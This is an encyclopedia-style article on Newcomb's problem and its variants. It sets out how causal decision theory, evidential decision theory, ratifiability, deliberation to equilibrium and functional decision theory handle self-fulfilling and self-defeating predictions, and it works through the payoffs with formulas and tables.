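# Newcomb-style problems with bombs and notes: self-fulfilling predictions and causal decision theory

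## Newcomb's problem and the two rules for choosing (1969–1981)

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their choices will bring. In it, someone or something called the predictor forecasts your choice with known accuracy and sets the payoffs according to the forecast before you choose. Philosophers have since built many variants. In some, you also learn what the predictor did from an open box, a letter or a note, and your reaction can make the forecast true or false. The best known of these is Bomb, which the philosopher Will MacAskill published in 2019. In Bomb, you read in a note that the free box holds a bomb, put there because the predictor expected you to pay for the safe box. The dispute over Bomb is largely about rules for choosing that philosophers worked out in the 1970s while trying to solve Newcomb's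 problem.

### The problem and the two arguments

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. Benford (2010), who worked with him, reports that Newcomb would have taken only one box: "why fight a God-like being?" The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of the problem in 1963 and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In March 1974 he restated it for a wider public in a long communication that fills most of Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

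There are two boxes, the first containing $1,000 and the second either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). The predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects you to take only that box. She leaves it empty if she expects you to take both, or to leave the matter to chance, for instance by tossing a coin. She makes her prediction and fills the box or leaves it empty before you choose, and you know all of this. Nozick gave no figure for her accuracy. He required only that you have enormous confidence in it, because she has been right about you and many other people before. Later versions, such as the one in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), make the first box transparent, so you can see the $1,000.

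| | Predictor expected one-boxing (second box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (second box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for two-boxing compares the two acts within each column of this table. The predictor has already acted, and the million is either in the box or it isn't. In both columns, two-boxing brings $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better however the world turns out, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

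The other argument starts from the predictor's record. She has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will leave with $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the second. Since you would rather have the million, you should take only the second box.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner after an earlier column on the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up was impossible. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. In a 2020 survey, 39 percent chose two boxes and 31 percent chose one.

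### Expected utility, and the evidential rule

We need a few terms to state the disagreement exactly. An *act* is one of the options open to you. A *state* is a way the world might be, in the respects that affect the result; here the states are "the second box is full" and "the second box is empty". An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, and the outcome's *utility* is a number for how much you want it, which we measure here in dollars. Your *credence* in a state is your degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by a credence.

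The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has an example that shows why the choice of credence needs care. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so not studying dominates. Her mistake is to weight "pass" and "fail" as though studying didn't make passing more likely.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) deals with the student by letting the weights vary with the act. You weight each outcome by your credence in the state *given* that you perform the act:

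V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × utility(a, s)

P(s | a) is your credence that s and a are both true, divided by your credence in a. It is defined only if your credence in a is above zero. The rule was already familiar in 1969, when philosophers knew decision theory mainly through Richard Jeffrey's version of it. According to the 2016 *Preface to this edition* of *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick framed the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's expected utility and dominance.

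Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate, in the sense that on the assumption that you perform either act, you are 99 percent confident she foresaw it. Then:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours taking one box by a wide margin, and it would still favour one box if the predictor were much less accurate. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy is barely above chance, at anything over 0.5005.

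### From correlation to influence

In his original essay, Nozick considered reconciling the two principles by using dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of your acts and V when they are not. He rejected this approach because of a case about two possible fathers.

In Nozick's example, a man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S is his father, he will die of it too. The gene for the disease also produces a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic. But becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene and will die early. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. The identity of the man's father was settled long ago, and his career can change only what he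 believes about it. Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether the acts influence the states, and that a correlation between them is not enough to rule it out.

He cautioned that a clear case does not decide a hard one merely by resembling it, and that whoever draws the comparison must also explain why the hard case seems less clear. Defenders of EDT have found a difference between the medical cases and Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes their "tickle defence" for the similar example of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. If the gene works by giving people a desire to smoke, then someone who notices the desire already has evidence that he carries the gene, and smoking adds no more. EDT then permits him to smoke. So the two rules may agree in the medical cases, but they still disagree in Newcomb's problem,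 because the set-up there makes the choice itself strong evidence about what is in the box.

Robert Stalnaker proposed the rule that fits Nozick's conclusion in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, published as Stalnaker (1980). The rule replaces the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I *were* to do this, that state *would* obtain". Your choice has no effect on a forecast from yesterday, so the probability that the box would be full if you took both is the probability that it is full. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. Such conditionals are awkward when chance is involved, because it is unclear whether a coin you never toss would have landed heads. Brian Skyrms and Lewis wrote versions of the rule that don't use them. Lewis's states are "dependency hypotheses", complete specifications of how the things you care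 about depend causally on what you do now. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he suggested that the rival versions have more in common than they appear to.

The shared idea is causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. When the states, k, are things your act cannot affect, the formula is

U(a) = Σₖ P(k) × utility(a, k)

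Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two rules in a common notation. Both rules weight the possible effects of an act by their probability given the act, so under both the student should study. The rules differ only in how they weight factors that the act cannot affect. For such a factor k and an act a, EDT uses P(k | a) and CDT uses P(k).

### Why causal choosers always take both boxes

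In Newcomb's problem the contents of the second box are such a factor. Let p be your credence that the box is full. Then:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000, and p has dropped out of the difference.

| Credence that the box is full | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
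| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor's accuracy matters only for setting p. A causal chooser who is sure she will take both boxes, and who trusts a 99 percent accurate predictor, should set p at 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from two-boxing, the same figure that EDT gave. The two rules disagree about one-boxing, which is worth $990,000 to her under EDT but $10,000 under CDT. The CDT figure is lower because the opaque box is very probably empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind will not change its contents.

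Some of Gardner's readers tried to avoid the dominance argument by using "she predicts correctly" and "she predicts incorrectly" as the states. Neither act then dominates, because one-boxing pays more if she is correct ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and two-boxing pays more if she is incorrect ($1,001,000 against nothing). But a causal theorist cannot hold these states fixed, because your act affects whether she was right. If the box is full, taking one box makes her prediction correct and taking both makes it incorrect.

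Causal theorists also have an argument, going back to Nozick, that needs no formula. In it, a friend who wants you to get as much money as possible has seen inside the second box. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the second is full or empty, so you know her advice before she gives it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that you may as well follow this advice even if the friend doesn't exist, because you already know which act is better in light of all the facts.

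A current formal statement comes from Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, which uses structural equations, a standard tool of statistics in which an equation for each variable shows how its causes determine it. Write A for the act, U for the resulting utility and m for the chooser's own model of the world. An EDT chooser picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; m), the average utility among cases where people perform a. A CDT chooser picks the one with the highest E(U(a); m), where U(a) is the utility that would result if something from outside *set* the act to a and left everything upstream of it alone. For Newcomb's problem the equation for utility is

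U = xA + z(1 − Y)

with x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000. A is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing, and Y is 1 if the predictor expected two-boxing and 0 otherwise. Setting A to 1 adds x and does nothing to Y. That is the dominance argument in one line. EDT favours one box whenever P(Y = 1 | A = 1) exceeds P(Y = 1 | A = 0) by more than x/z, which is 0.001. With the 99 percent predictor the gap is 0.98.

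### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers object that nearly all the people who took one box are millionaires, while nearly all those who took both have a thousand dollars. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives this taunt its name and answers it for the causal theorist. Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational before they chose. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrationality causes the reward.

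Two-boxers expect the predictor to have foreseen their choice. Nozick noted that they expect to end up with $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Stalnaker thought that, after choosing, they should even bet against getting the million. If they had taken only one box, it would have been rational to bet the other way, but he saw this as no reason for regret, because they could have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Schwarz compares this to air travel, where people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket will not make you rich.

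This is a good reply to the bare statistics, because two-boxers did better among people who faced a full box and also among people who faced an empty one. But a one-boxer can answer that you do not know which group you are in, and that your own choice is the best evidence you will get. Lewis saw this and, to his regret, called the exchange a standoff. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor might enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. They can't, because an evidential theorist can never expect in advance that irrationality will pay, while a causal theorist can. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on she will leave the million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. This story contradicts itself. If that choice is one-boxing, her announcement makes one-boxing strong evidence that the box is full,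 and so rational by EDT's standard. The same happens with two-boxing. If the two acts tie, she never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the acts do not tie.

Some who heard the argument objected that an EDT chooser might be certain of two-boxing. Her credences conditional on one-boxing would then be undefined, and the contradiction would not arise. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do.

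According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists may grant, without giving up their rule, that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, which would bring about the favourable forecast. Such preparation does cause the million to be there, as does precommitment (binding yourself to an act before the prediction). Causal theorists still hold that two-boxing is rational for someone already standing before the boxes. Several of Gardner's readers made the same distinction. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor had not yet made her forecast, and would take both if she had made it before they ever considered the problem. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute, and Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

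Sjölander calculates who ends up richer by imagining a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when people follow CDT rather than EDT. The CDT population does better on average if Δ is below $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and schooling, and teaching the theory changes none of these, Δ is 0 and the CDT population is $1,000 per person richer. If the forecast follows people's decision theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and the CDT population is $999,000 per person poorer. I doubt a two-boxer needs to dispute any of this, because the calculation evaluates teaching a theory before the forecast, while two-boxers defend a choice made after it.

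### What the chooser does not see

All of these calculations assume that you don't know the forecast when you choose, and EDT's advice depends on that assumption. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you the inside of the second box unless you pay her. Once you have seen the contents, your choice gives you no further evidence about them, so you should take both boxes even by EDT's standard. A reliable predictor will have foreseen that and left the box empty. An EDT chooser will therefore pay not to see inside. The textbook exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets the price at £100,000, and with the 99 percent predictor she should be willing to pay up to $979,000, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000. A causal chooser would pay nothing, because she will take both boxes either way.

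Sjölander's causal diagram for Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the prediction to the act. Sjölander explains that the agent does not know the prediction and so cannot react to it. With a glass box or a note from the predictor, the diagram needs that arrow, because the prediction can then help cause the choice it was about.

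## Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves (1978–2016)

In Newcomb's problem, a causal chooser doesn't need to know whether the second box is full, because two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead however likely she thinks that is. In prediction problems where neither act dominates, she has to estimate what the predictor did, and her best evidence may be what she expects herself to do. Her estimate then changes as she deliberates, and CDT's advice can change with it.

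### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed this difficulty in the 1978 paper that set out CDT. They used a story that dates back at least to the ninth century and that Somerset Maugham retold in his play *Sheppey* (1933). Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes their version. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The terrified man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

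Gibbard and Harper add the details that turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The entries are made weeks in advance from "highly reliable predictions". The man knows all this and knows that the book has an entry for him tomorrow.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let p be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo. Then:

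U(Aleppo) = 1 − p

U(Damascus) = p

He should ride to Aleppo if p is below one half. Suppose it is, and he decides to ride. His decision is strong evidence that the book names Aleppo. If the predictions are 99 percent accurate, p rises to 0.99, and his chance of survival is now 0.99 in Damascus and 0.01 in Aleppo. So he decides to stay, p falls to 0.01, and Aleppo looks better again. Each forecast is self-defeating because it gives the man a reason not to do what the predictor expected.

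An evidential chooser does not have this problem. Under EDT, the man will almost certainly die whichever city he chooses. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus*, he will therefore choose the city where he can spend his last days more comfortably.

The pattern doesn't need a predictor. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow imagines that you travel back in time to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and you can stop only one of them. You know from history books that the library burns, so whichever general you stop, the other one had the orders.

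Gallow is among the philosophers troubled by this instability in a theory of rational choice. CDT may permit you to stop the left general, but once you act on the permission, you learn what you are doing and the permission lapses. Gallow doubts that a permission that lapses whenever you use it is a real permission. Armendt sees nothing wrong with the instability, because the later advice responds to new information. An adviser who keeps receiving relevant news ought to change his advice, though wavering for no reason would make him a bad adviser.

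### The Nice Demon and the two boxes

Brian Skyrms described a pair of demons in 1982. The Mean Demon, like Death with his appointment book, punishes you for doing what he foresaw, and the Nice Demon rewards you for it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) gives a version in which the Nice Demon has already predicted which of two acts you will choose. You get 1 if he correctly predicted the first act, 2 if he correctly predicted the second, and nothing if he was wrong. You are certain that he is right, and you start out 90 percent confident that he foresaw the first act.

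Under CDT, the first act is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A causal chooser with these credences should therefore choose the first, even though she is certain that anyone who chooses the second leaves with twice as much.

The oddity is plainer with a larger gap between the rewards. Suppose there are two closed boxes and you may take one. Box A holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take A, and is otherwise empty. Box B holds $10 if she expected you to take B, and is otherwise empty. Let p now be your credence that she expected A. Then:

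U(A) = 100p

U(B) = 10(1 − p)

The two are equal when 100p = 10 − 10p, so p = 1/11, or about 9 percent. If p is lower, a causal chooser should take box B.

| Credence p that the predictor expected A | U(A) | U(B) | Better by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 | B |
| 0.05 | $5 | $9.50 | B |
| 1/11 | $9.09 | $9.09 | tie |
| 0.15 | $15 | $8.50 | A |
| 0.5 | $50 | $5 | A |
| 1 | $100 | $0 | A |

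EDT favours box A whatever your starting credence. If the predictor is always right, taking A is worth $100 and taking B is worth $10. If she is right 99 percent of the time about either choice, they are worth $99 and $9.90.

Here a forecast of either choice is self-fulfilling. If the predictor expected you to take B, only B contains money, and the more firmly you believe she expected this, the more reason you have to take B. If you do, you find $10 and see that A was empty. You made the better choice given the prediction, but you still have $90 less than the people who took A.

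Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss what a person *subjectively* ought to do, meaning what she ought to do given her beliefs. A hungry guest at a party subjectively ought to eat the delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres even if, unknown to her, they carry a lethal strain of botulism. On some theories, including CDT, what a person subjectively ought to do sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. Hare and Hedden call this feature Decision Dependence. For example, CDT can recommend different choices to two people who face the same boxes and trust the predictor equally, if one is 5 percent confident that she will take A and the other is 15 percent confident.

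### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, whose version of expected utility is EDT, came to think that it gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he tried to correct it by asking choosers to look ahead to the moment when they have decided. A ratifiable choice is one that still looks best by CDT's standard once you are confident that you will make it. Jeffrey's own definition was informal, and Skyrms made it precise. Write U(b | a) for the causal expected utility that act b would have if you updated your credences about the states on the news that you will perform a:

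U(b | a) = Σₖ P(k | a) × utility(b, k)

Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every alternative b.

To apply the test, you suppose that you have settled on an act and revise your credences about what the predictor did. You then compare that act with the others, using the same revised credences for all of them. If another act now looks better, the one you settled on fails. The table shows the results for a predictor who is 99 percent accurate.

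| Act you have settled on | Its expected utility | The alternative's expected utility | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box | $990,000 | $991,000 | no |
| Newcomb: both boxes | $11,000 | $10,000 | yes |
| Ride to Aleppo | 0.01 | 0.99 | no |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.01 | 0.99 | no |
| Take box A | $99 | $0.10 | yes |
| Take box B | $9.90 | $1 | yes |

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes the test, as Jeffrey wanted. The test rules out both cities in the Damascus case and neither option in the case with boxes A and B.

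Box B is ratifiable only because the predictor is so accurate. If she were right 90 percent of the time, someone who had settled on B would still be 10 percent confident that she had expected A. Box A would then be worth $10 to him and box B $9, so he would have a reason to switch. The threshold is an accuracy of 10/11, or about 91 percent. Above it, the more accurate she is, the stronger his reason to stay with B, even though it is the poorer choice.

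In the Damascus case, Harper proposed in 1986 that the man toss a coin. If the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land, each city gives the man an even chance of survival, and once he has decided to toss, he has no reason to prefer another option. But a predictor might foresee the result, or penalise people who toss a coin, as Nozick's does by leaving the second box empty. Paul Weirich suggested that Death could notice the man was randomising, interrupt his other appointments and find the man wherever he was. Armendt warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding an option that the problem did not include.

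### Deliberating to equilibrium

The man in Damascus changes his mind so violently because he treats each passing inclination as a settled decision. Skyrms studied what happens if a chooser revises her credences more gradually. She begins with a credence in each act she might perform, and so with credences about what the predictor did. She works out which acts have higher expected utility than the status quo, which is the average of all the acts' expected utilities, weighted by her credence that she will perform each. She then becomes more confident that she will perform those better acts, revises her credences about the predictor to match, and calculates again. Skyrms says such a rule "seeks the good". The process has reached *equilibrium* when the calculation gives her no further reason to change her credences.

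Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictions in Death's book are certain to be right, and that the man starts out 30 percent confident that he will go to Aleppo. He then sees a 0.7 chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 0.3 chance in Damascus, so he becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo. If he always raises his credence by a quarter of the difference between the two chances, it goes from 0.30 to 0.40, then to 0.45 and 0.475, and approaches one half. At one half the cities look equally good and he stops. With larger steps he might overshoot and swing back and forth, but Armendt notes that in this problem a continuous process that seeks the good always converges.

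The resting point can differ from one half. Skyrms's Mean Demon predicts which of two acts you will choose. If he is right, you lose 50 for choosing the first and 100 for choosing the second, and if he is wrong, you lose nothing. The two acts have the same expected loss when you are two-thirds confident that he predicted the first, since 2/3 × 50 and 1/3 × 100 both equal 33⅓. If you are sure that he is never wrong, you also know that you will lose at least 50.

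Philosophers disagree about how much of this process rationality requires, and Armendt compares the main positions. Frank Arntzenius held in 2008 that an ideally rational person must always be in equilibrium, and that the step-by-step story is only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. James Joyce argued in 2012 that you should use all the free information relevant to your decision before you act. This includes your current evaluations, because they are evidence of what you will do and therefore of what the predictor did. If you keep taking them into account, you will reach equilibrium, where you may pick either of the tied acts. Skyrms was less demanding. He thought that you might have to act before reaching equilibrium, and that until then your present expected utilities are in a sense your best estimates. Armendt agrees, and holds that CDT gives correct advice at every stage,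 given your credences at that stage. He adds that anyone who sees where the deliberation is heading can save time and "just pick".

This account also gave causal theorists an answer to Andy Egan, who published a well-known set of counterexamples to CDT in 2007. In one of them, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. A hit would be worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She knows that a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. If h is her credence that she would hit, shooting is worth 10h − 10(1 − h), which is positive when h is above one half. At first Mary is fairly confident that she won't shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit. CDT therefore favours shooting. Egan objected that it is irrational to choose an act you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

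Armendt replies that Mary expects shooting to turn out worse only after she has leaned towards it and taken that as evidence of the lesion, and by then CDT favours holding back. If she leans towards holding back, shooting looks better again. Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping this deliberation after one step, for no stated reason. His reply refutes the charge that CDT recommends an act Mary expects to be worse. It won't satisfy people who are sure that she should not shoot, because at equilibrium the acts are tied and she may pick either.

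Schwarz, writing on his blog about a similar case in a book by Arif Ahmed, thinks that a rational person in such a case ends up undecided. He has also described a version in which indecision is fatal. Death is right only 60 percent of the time, but his sister is watching and will kill you at once if you end up unsure of what you will do. Committing yourself to one city seems sensible, since it gives you a 40 percent chance of surviving, but neither city is ratifiable, because once you have committed yourself the other one offers 60 percent. Schwarz considers treating this as a dilemma in which every act is irrational, or accepting that decision theory yields no recommendation when there is no equilibrium, but he is unsure what to say. So deliberation to equilibrium gives causal theorists a coherent account of ordinary self-defeating cases, as long as indecision itself is not too harmful.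 Another such case, Adversarial Offer, in which a seller profits from causal choosers, raises a separate objection.

### Two stable answers

With boxes A and B, deliberation works in the opposite direction. Suppose again that the predictor is never wrong, so that an agent's credence that the predictor expected A equals her credence that she will take A. An agent who starts at 5 percent values box A at $5 and box B at $9.50. She becomes more confident that she will take B, and when her credence in taking A has fallen to 2 percent, she values A at $2 and B at $9.80. She ends up certain of taking B. An agent who starts at 15 percent values A at $15 and B at $8.50, and ends up certain of taking A. Both have followed Skyrms's procedure and end with a ratifiable choice.

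There is a third equilibrium at exactly 1/11, where the boxes are tied at $9.09, but it is unstable, because even a slight inclination towards one box grows. Gallow finds the same pattern of three equilibria in a decision about which of two embryos to fertilise. Suppose that only the interests of people who actually come to exist count, and that either embryo would grow into someone with a life worth living. Whichever embryo you choose, you will have done better than if you had chosen the other, because only the child you chose has interests that count. Gallow's complaint about lapsing permissions then applies to prohibitions too. A person who expects to fertilise the embryo on the right does wrong, by CDT's standard, if she fertilises the one on the left, but her act becomes rational as soon as she does it.

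Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, thought that in the Nice Demon case only the act that pays 2 is rational, although both are ratifiable. He considered a rule of Harper's that discards the acts that are not ratifiable and selects the remaining act whose expected utility is highest at the last moment of deliberation. With our boxes, a chooser who follows this rule still takes B if her last-moment credence in A is 5 percent. Weirich objected that these expected utilities are out of date once she has decided, because they omit the information her decision provides. His own rule first removes any act that would be worse than some alternative once she had chosen it, unless a chain of such comparisons would lead back to that act, as in Damascus. It then selects the remaining act with the best expected outcome, taking into account what the predictor would have done in each case.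 With our boxes, this rule selects A.

Arntzenius reaches the same answer by a different method. As Gallow reports, he ranks the equilibria and counts an act as rational only if you might perform it in one of the best equilibria. The equilibrium in which you are certain of taking A is worth $100, while the other two are worth $10 and $9.09. But a causal theorist seems to have little reason to accept either repair. If a woman has taken B on a hundred similar occasions, she may have excellent evidence that she will do so again and that the predictor knew it. Box A is then almost certainly empty, so the fact that other people find $100 in it gives her no reason to take it.

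Gallow also proves that, given two modest assumptions, any theory whose advice doesn't depend on what you expect to do violates the Sure Thing Principle. This principle lets you ignore possibilities in which your options are equally good, as long as your choice doesn't affect whether they arise. Suppose a bet neither wins nor loses you anything if the world ends tonight. You can then decide whether to take it by assuming that the world won't end. The first assumption is that it is irrational to choose an act whose best result is worse than the worst result of every alternative. The second is that people who are neutral about risk treat an expected sum like a known one. The usual form of CDT satisfies the principle, but Arntzenius's version does not.

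Skyrms used the Nice Demon case to prove that no reasonable model of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree for every set of starting credences by the time a person acts. Some philosophers had hoped that ratifiability would secure this agreement. Skyrms found that the two rules can agree in Newcomb's problem. If you know that you will do what is best by CDT's standard, you already know that you will take both boxes, so EDT no longer has a defined value for one-boxing. In the Nice Demon case, the same knowledge leaves open which act you will perform, because both are ratifiable. You are certain that the demon is right, and you cannot lose that certainty through deliberation alone without exposing yourself to bets that guarantee a loss. The evidential values of the two acts therefore stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. But if you settle on the first act, its causal expected utility is 1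 and that of the second is 0.

Skyrms allowed that the agreement might still hold for special kinds of rational people who would never have such starting credences. Philosophers are still looking for such agreement. Simon Huttegger has developed a theory of deliberation that reconciles the two rules in Newcomb's problem, and Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) extends it to unstable decisions. In *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020), Lauro and Huttegger defend CDT against an argument of Hare and Hedden's. They point out that a decision problem's description can leave important features of the deliberation open, and argue that this undermines the objection.

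### Control over evidence and control over the boxes

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow uses a case called No Difference to explain why a causal theorist distrusts the idea that you should just decide to take box A and collect the $100. That idea is probably most people's first thought about boxes A and B. In No Difference, you may take either of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. If the predictor expected you to take Lefty, both boxes contain $100, and if she expected you to take Righty, both contain $10. You are certain that she was right.

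EDT requires you to take Lefty, which is worth $100 by its standard, against $10 for Righty. By CDT's standard the two are equally good, because both boxes contain the same amount. Gallow grants that you seem to have a reason to take Lefty, and explains this by how your evidence changes as you decide. As you incline towards Lefty, you acquire evidence that both boxes contain $100, and as you incline towards Righty, you lose it. You therefore control how confident you should be that the money is there, and Gallow thinks that we easily mistake this for control over whether it is there, which you don't have.

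To separate the two, Gallow suggests watching a friend make the decision when you can see inside the boxes. If your friend follows EDT, he will pay up to $90 to take Lefty rather than Righty. Whether you see $100 in each box or $10 in each, he is wasting his money, because he could get the same amount from Righty for nothing. Gallow recalls Lewis's complaint that evidential theorists recommend "an irrational policy of managing the news". An evidential theorist can answer, as one-boxers do, that people who pay $89 for Lefty leave with $11, while those who take Righty leave with $10.

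The reply carries over to boxes A and B, but with less force. If you could see that the predictor had expected your friend to take B, you would want him to take B, since A would be empty. You would not want him to take A in order to seem like the kind of person who finds $100. In this respect, someone who takes B and leaves with $10 has made no mistake. But in No Difference, as in Newcomb's problem, you would give your friend the same advice whatever you saw inside, so he could follow it without hearing it. Here you would recommend A to some people and B to others. A causal chooser has to guess which advice he would get, and with nothing else to go on, he must base that guess on what he expects himself to do. Gallow's distinction explains why he cannot fill box A by deciding to take it, but it gives him no reason, while he is still undecided, to start above 1/11 rather than below.

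All this depends on the boxes being closed. If the predictor left a truthful note saying she had expected you to take box B, your credence p would fall to 0. EDT would then recommend taking box B, as CDT does, and taking it would fulfil the prediction you had just read.

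## Predictors who reveal what they have done: transparent boxes and letters (2006–2018)

In Newcomb's problem too, EDT agrees with CDT once the boxes are open, and followers of both rules do badly. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to do better in such cases. Its defenders also discuss a letter that reveals only part of what the predictor knows. In that case EDT and CDT disagree again, and followers of EDT, not CDT, lose money.

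### Two full boxes and a ride out of the desert

In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher made both of Newcomb's boxes transparent, so you see what they contain before you choose. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if she expects that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares took up this version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

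You are now certain that the million is there whether you take one box or both, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000 by both standards. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate about how people would respond to two full boxes, people who follow either rule will nearly always find the second box empty.

The predictor forecasts what you would do if you saw the million, even if you never see it. This keeps the problem well defined. If she had to forecast which boxes you will actually take, either forecast would come true for some people. Someone who takes one box when the second is full and both when it is empty would confirm whichever forecast she made, so she would need some other reason to choose between them.

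Yudkowsky and Soares compare this problem with one they credit to the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert when a driver offers you a ride to the city, on condition that you withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make you pay once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1 million. Once you are in the city, paying has no good effects, so under CDT you should keep the money. The same is true under EDT, because you already know that you survived, and paying would be evidence only that you are $1,000 poorer. If you follow either theory and know yourself well, you cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you to die.

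The two problems have the same structure. The driver rescues you if she expects you to pay, just as the predictor fills the box if she expects you to leave the $1,000. With the figures above, each result in the hitchhiker's problem is $1,001,000 lower than the corresponding result in the box problem.

| | Transparent boxes: would leave the $1,000 | Transparent boxes: would take both | Hitchhiker: would pay | Hitchhiker: would not pay |
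|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast (99%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Wrong forecast (1%) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |

Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording of the stories is responsible, since we picture money left in a box in one and death in the desert in the other. They add that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. A causal theorist can take this point further than they do. If you care more about keeping your word than about $1,000, CDT itself tells you to pay. The two problems match only for a hitchhiker who cares about nothing except survival and money.

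Causal and evidential choosers would both gladly precommit. A contract that forced you to pay would cause the driver to rescue you, so a causal chooser would sign it in the desert, and his only regret would be having to keep it. An evidential chooser could bind herself to one-boxing in the same way, but *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that she would have to understand the whole set-up and have the chance to precommit before seeing the boxes' contents.

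### Functional decision theory

Under FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including in the predictor's model of you. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes your beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. An FDT chooser picks the output that would lead to the best result.

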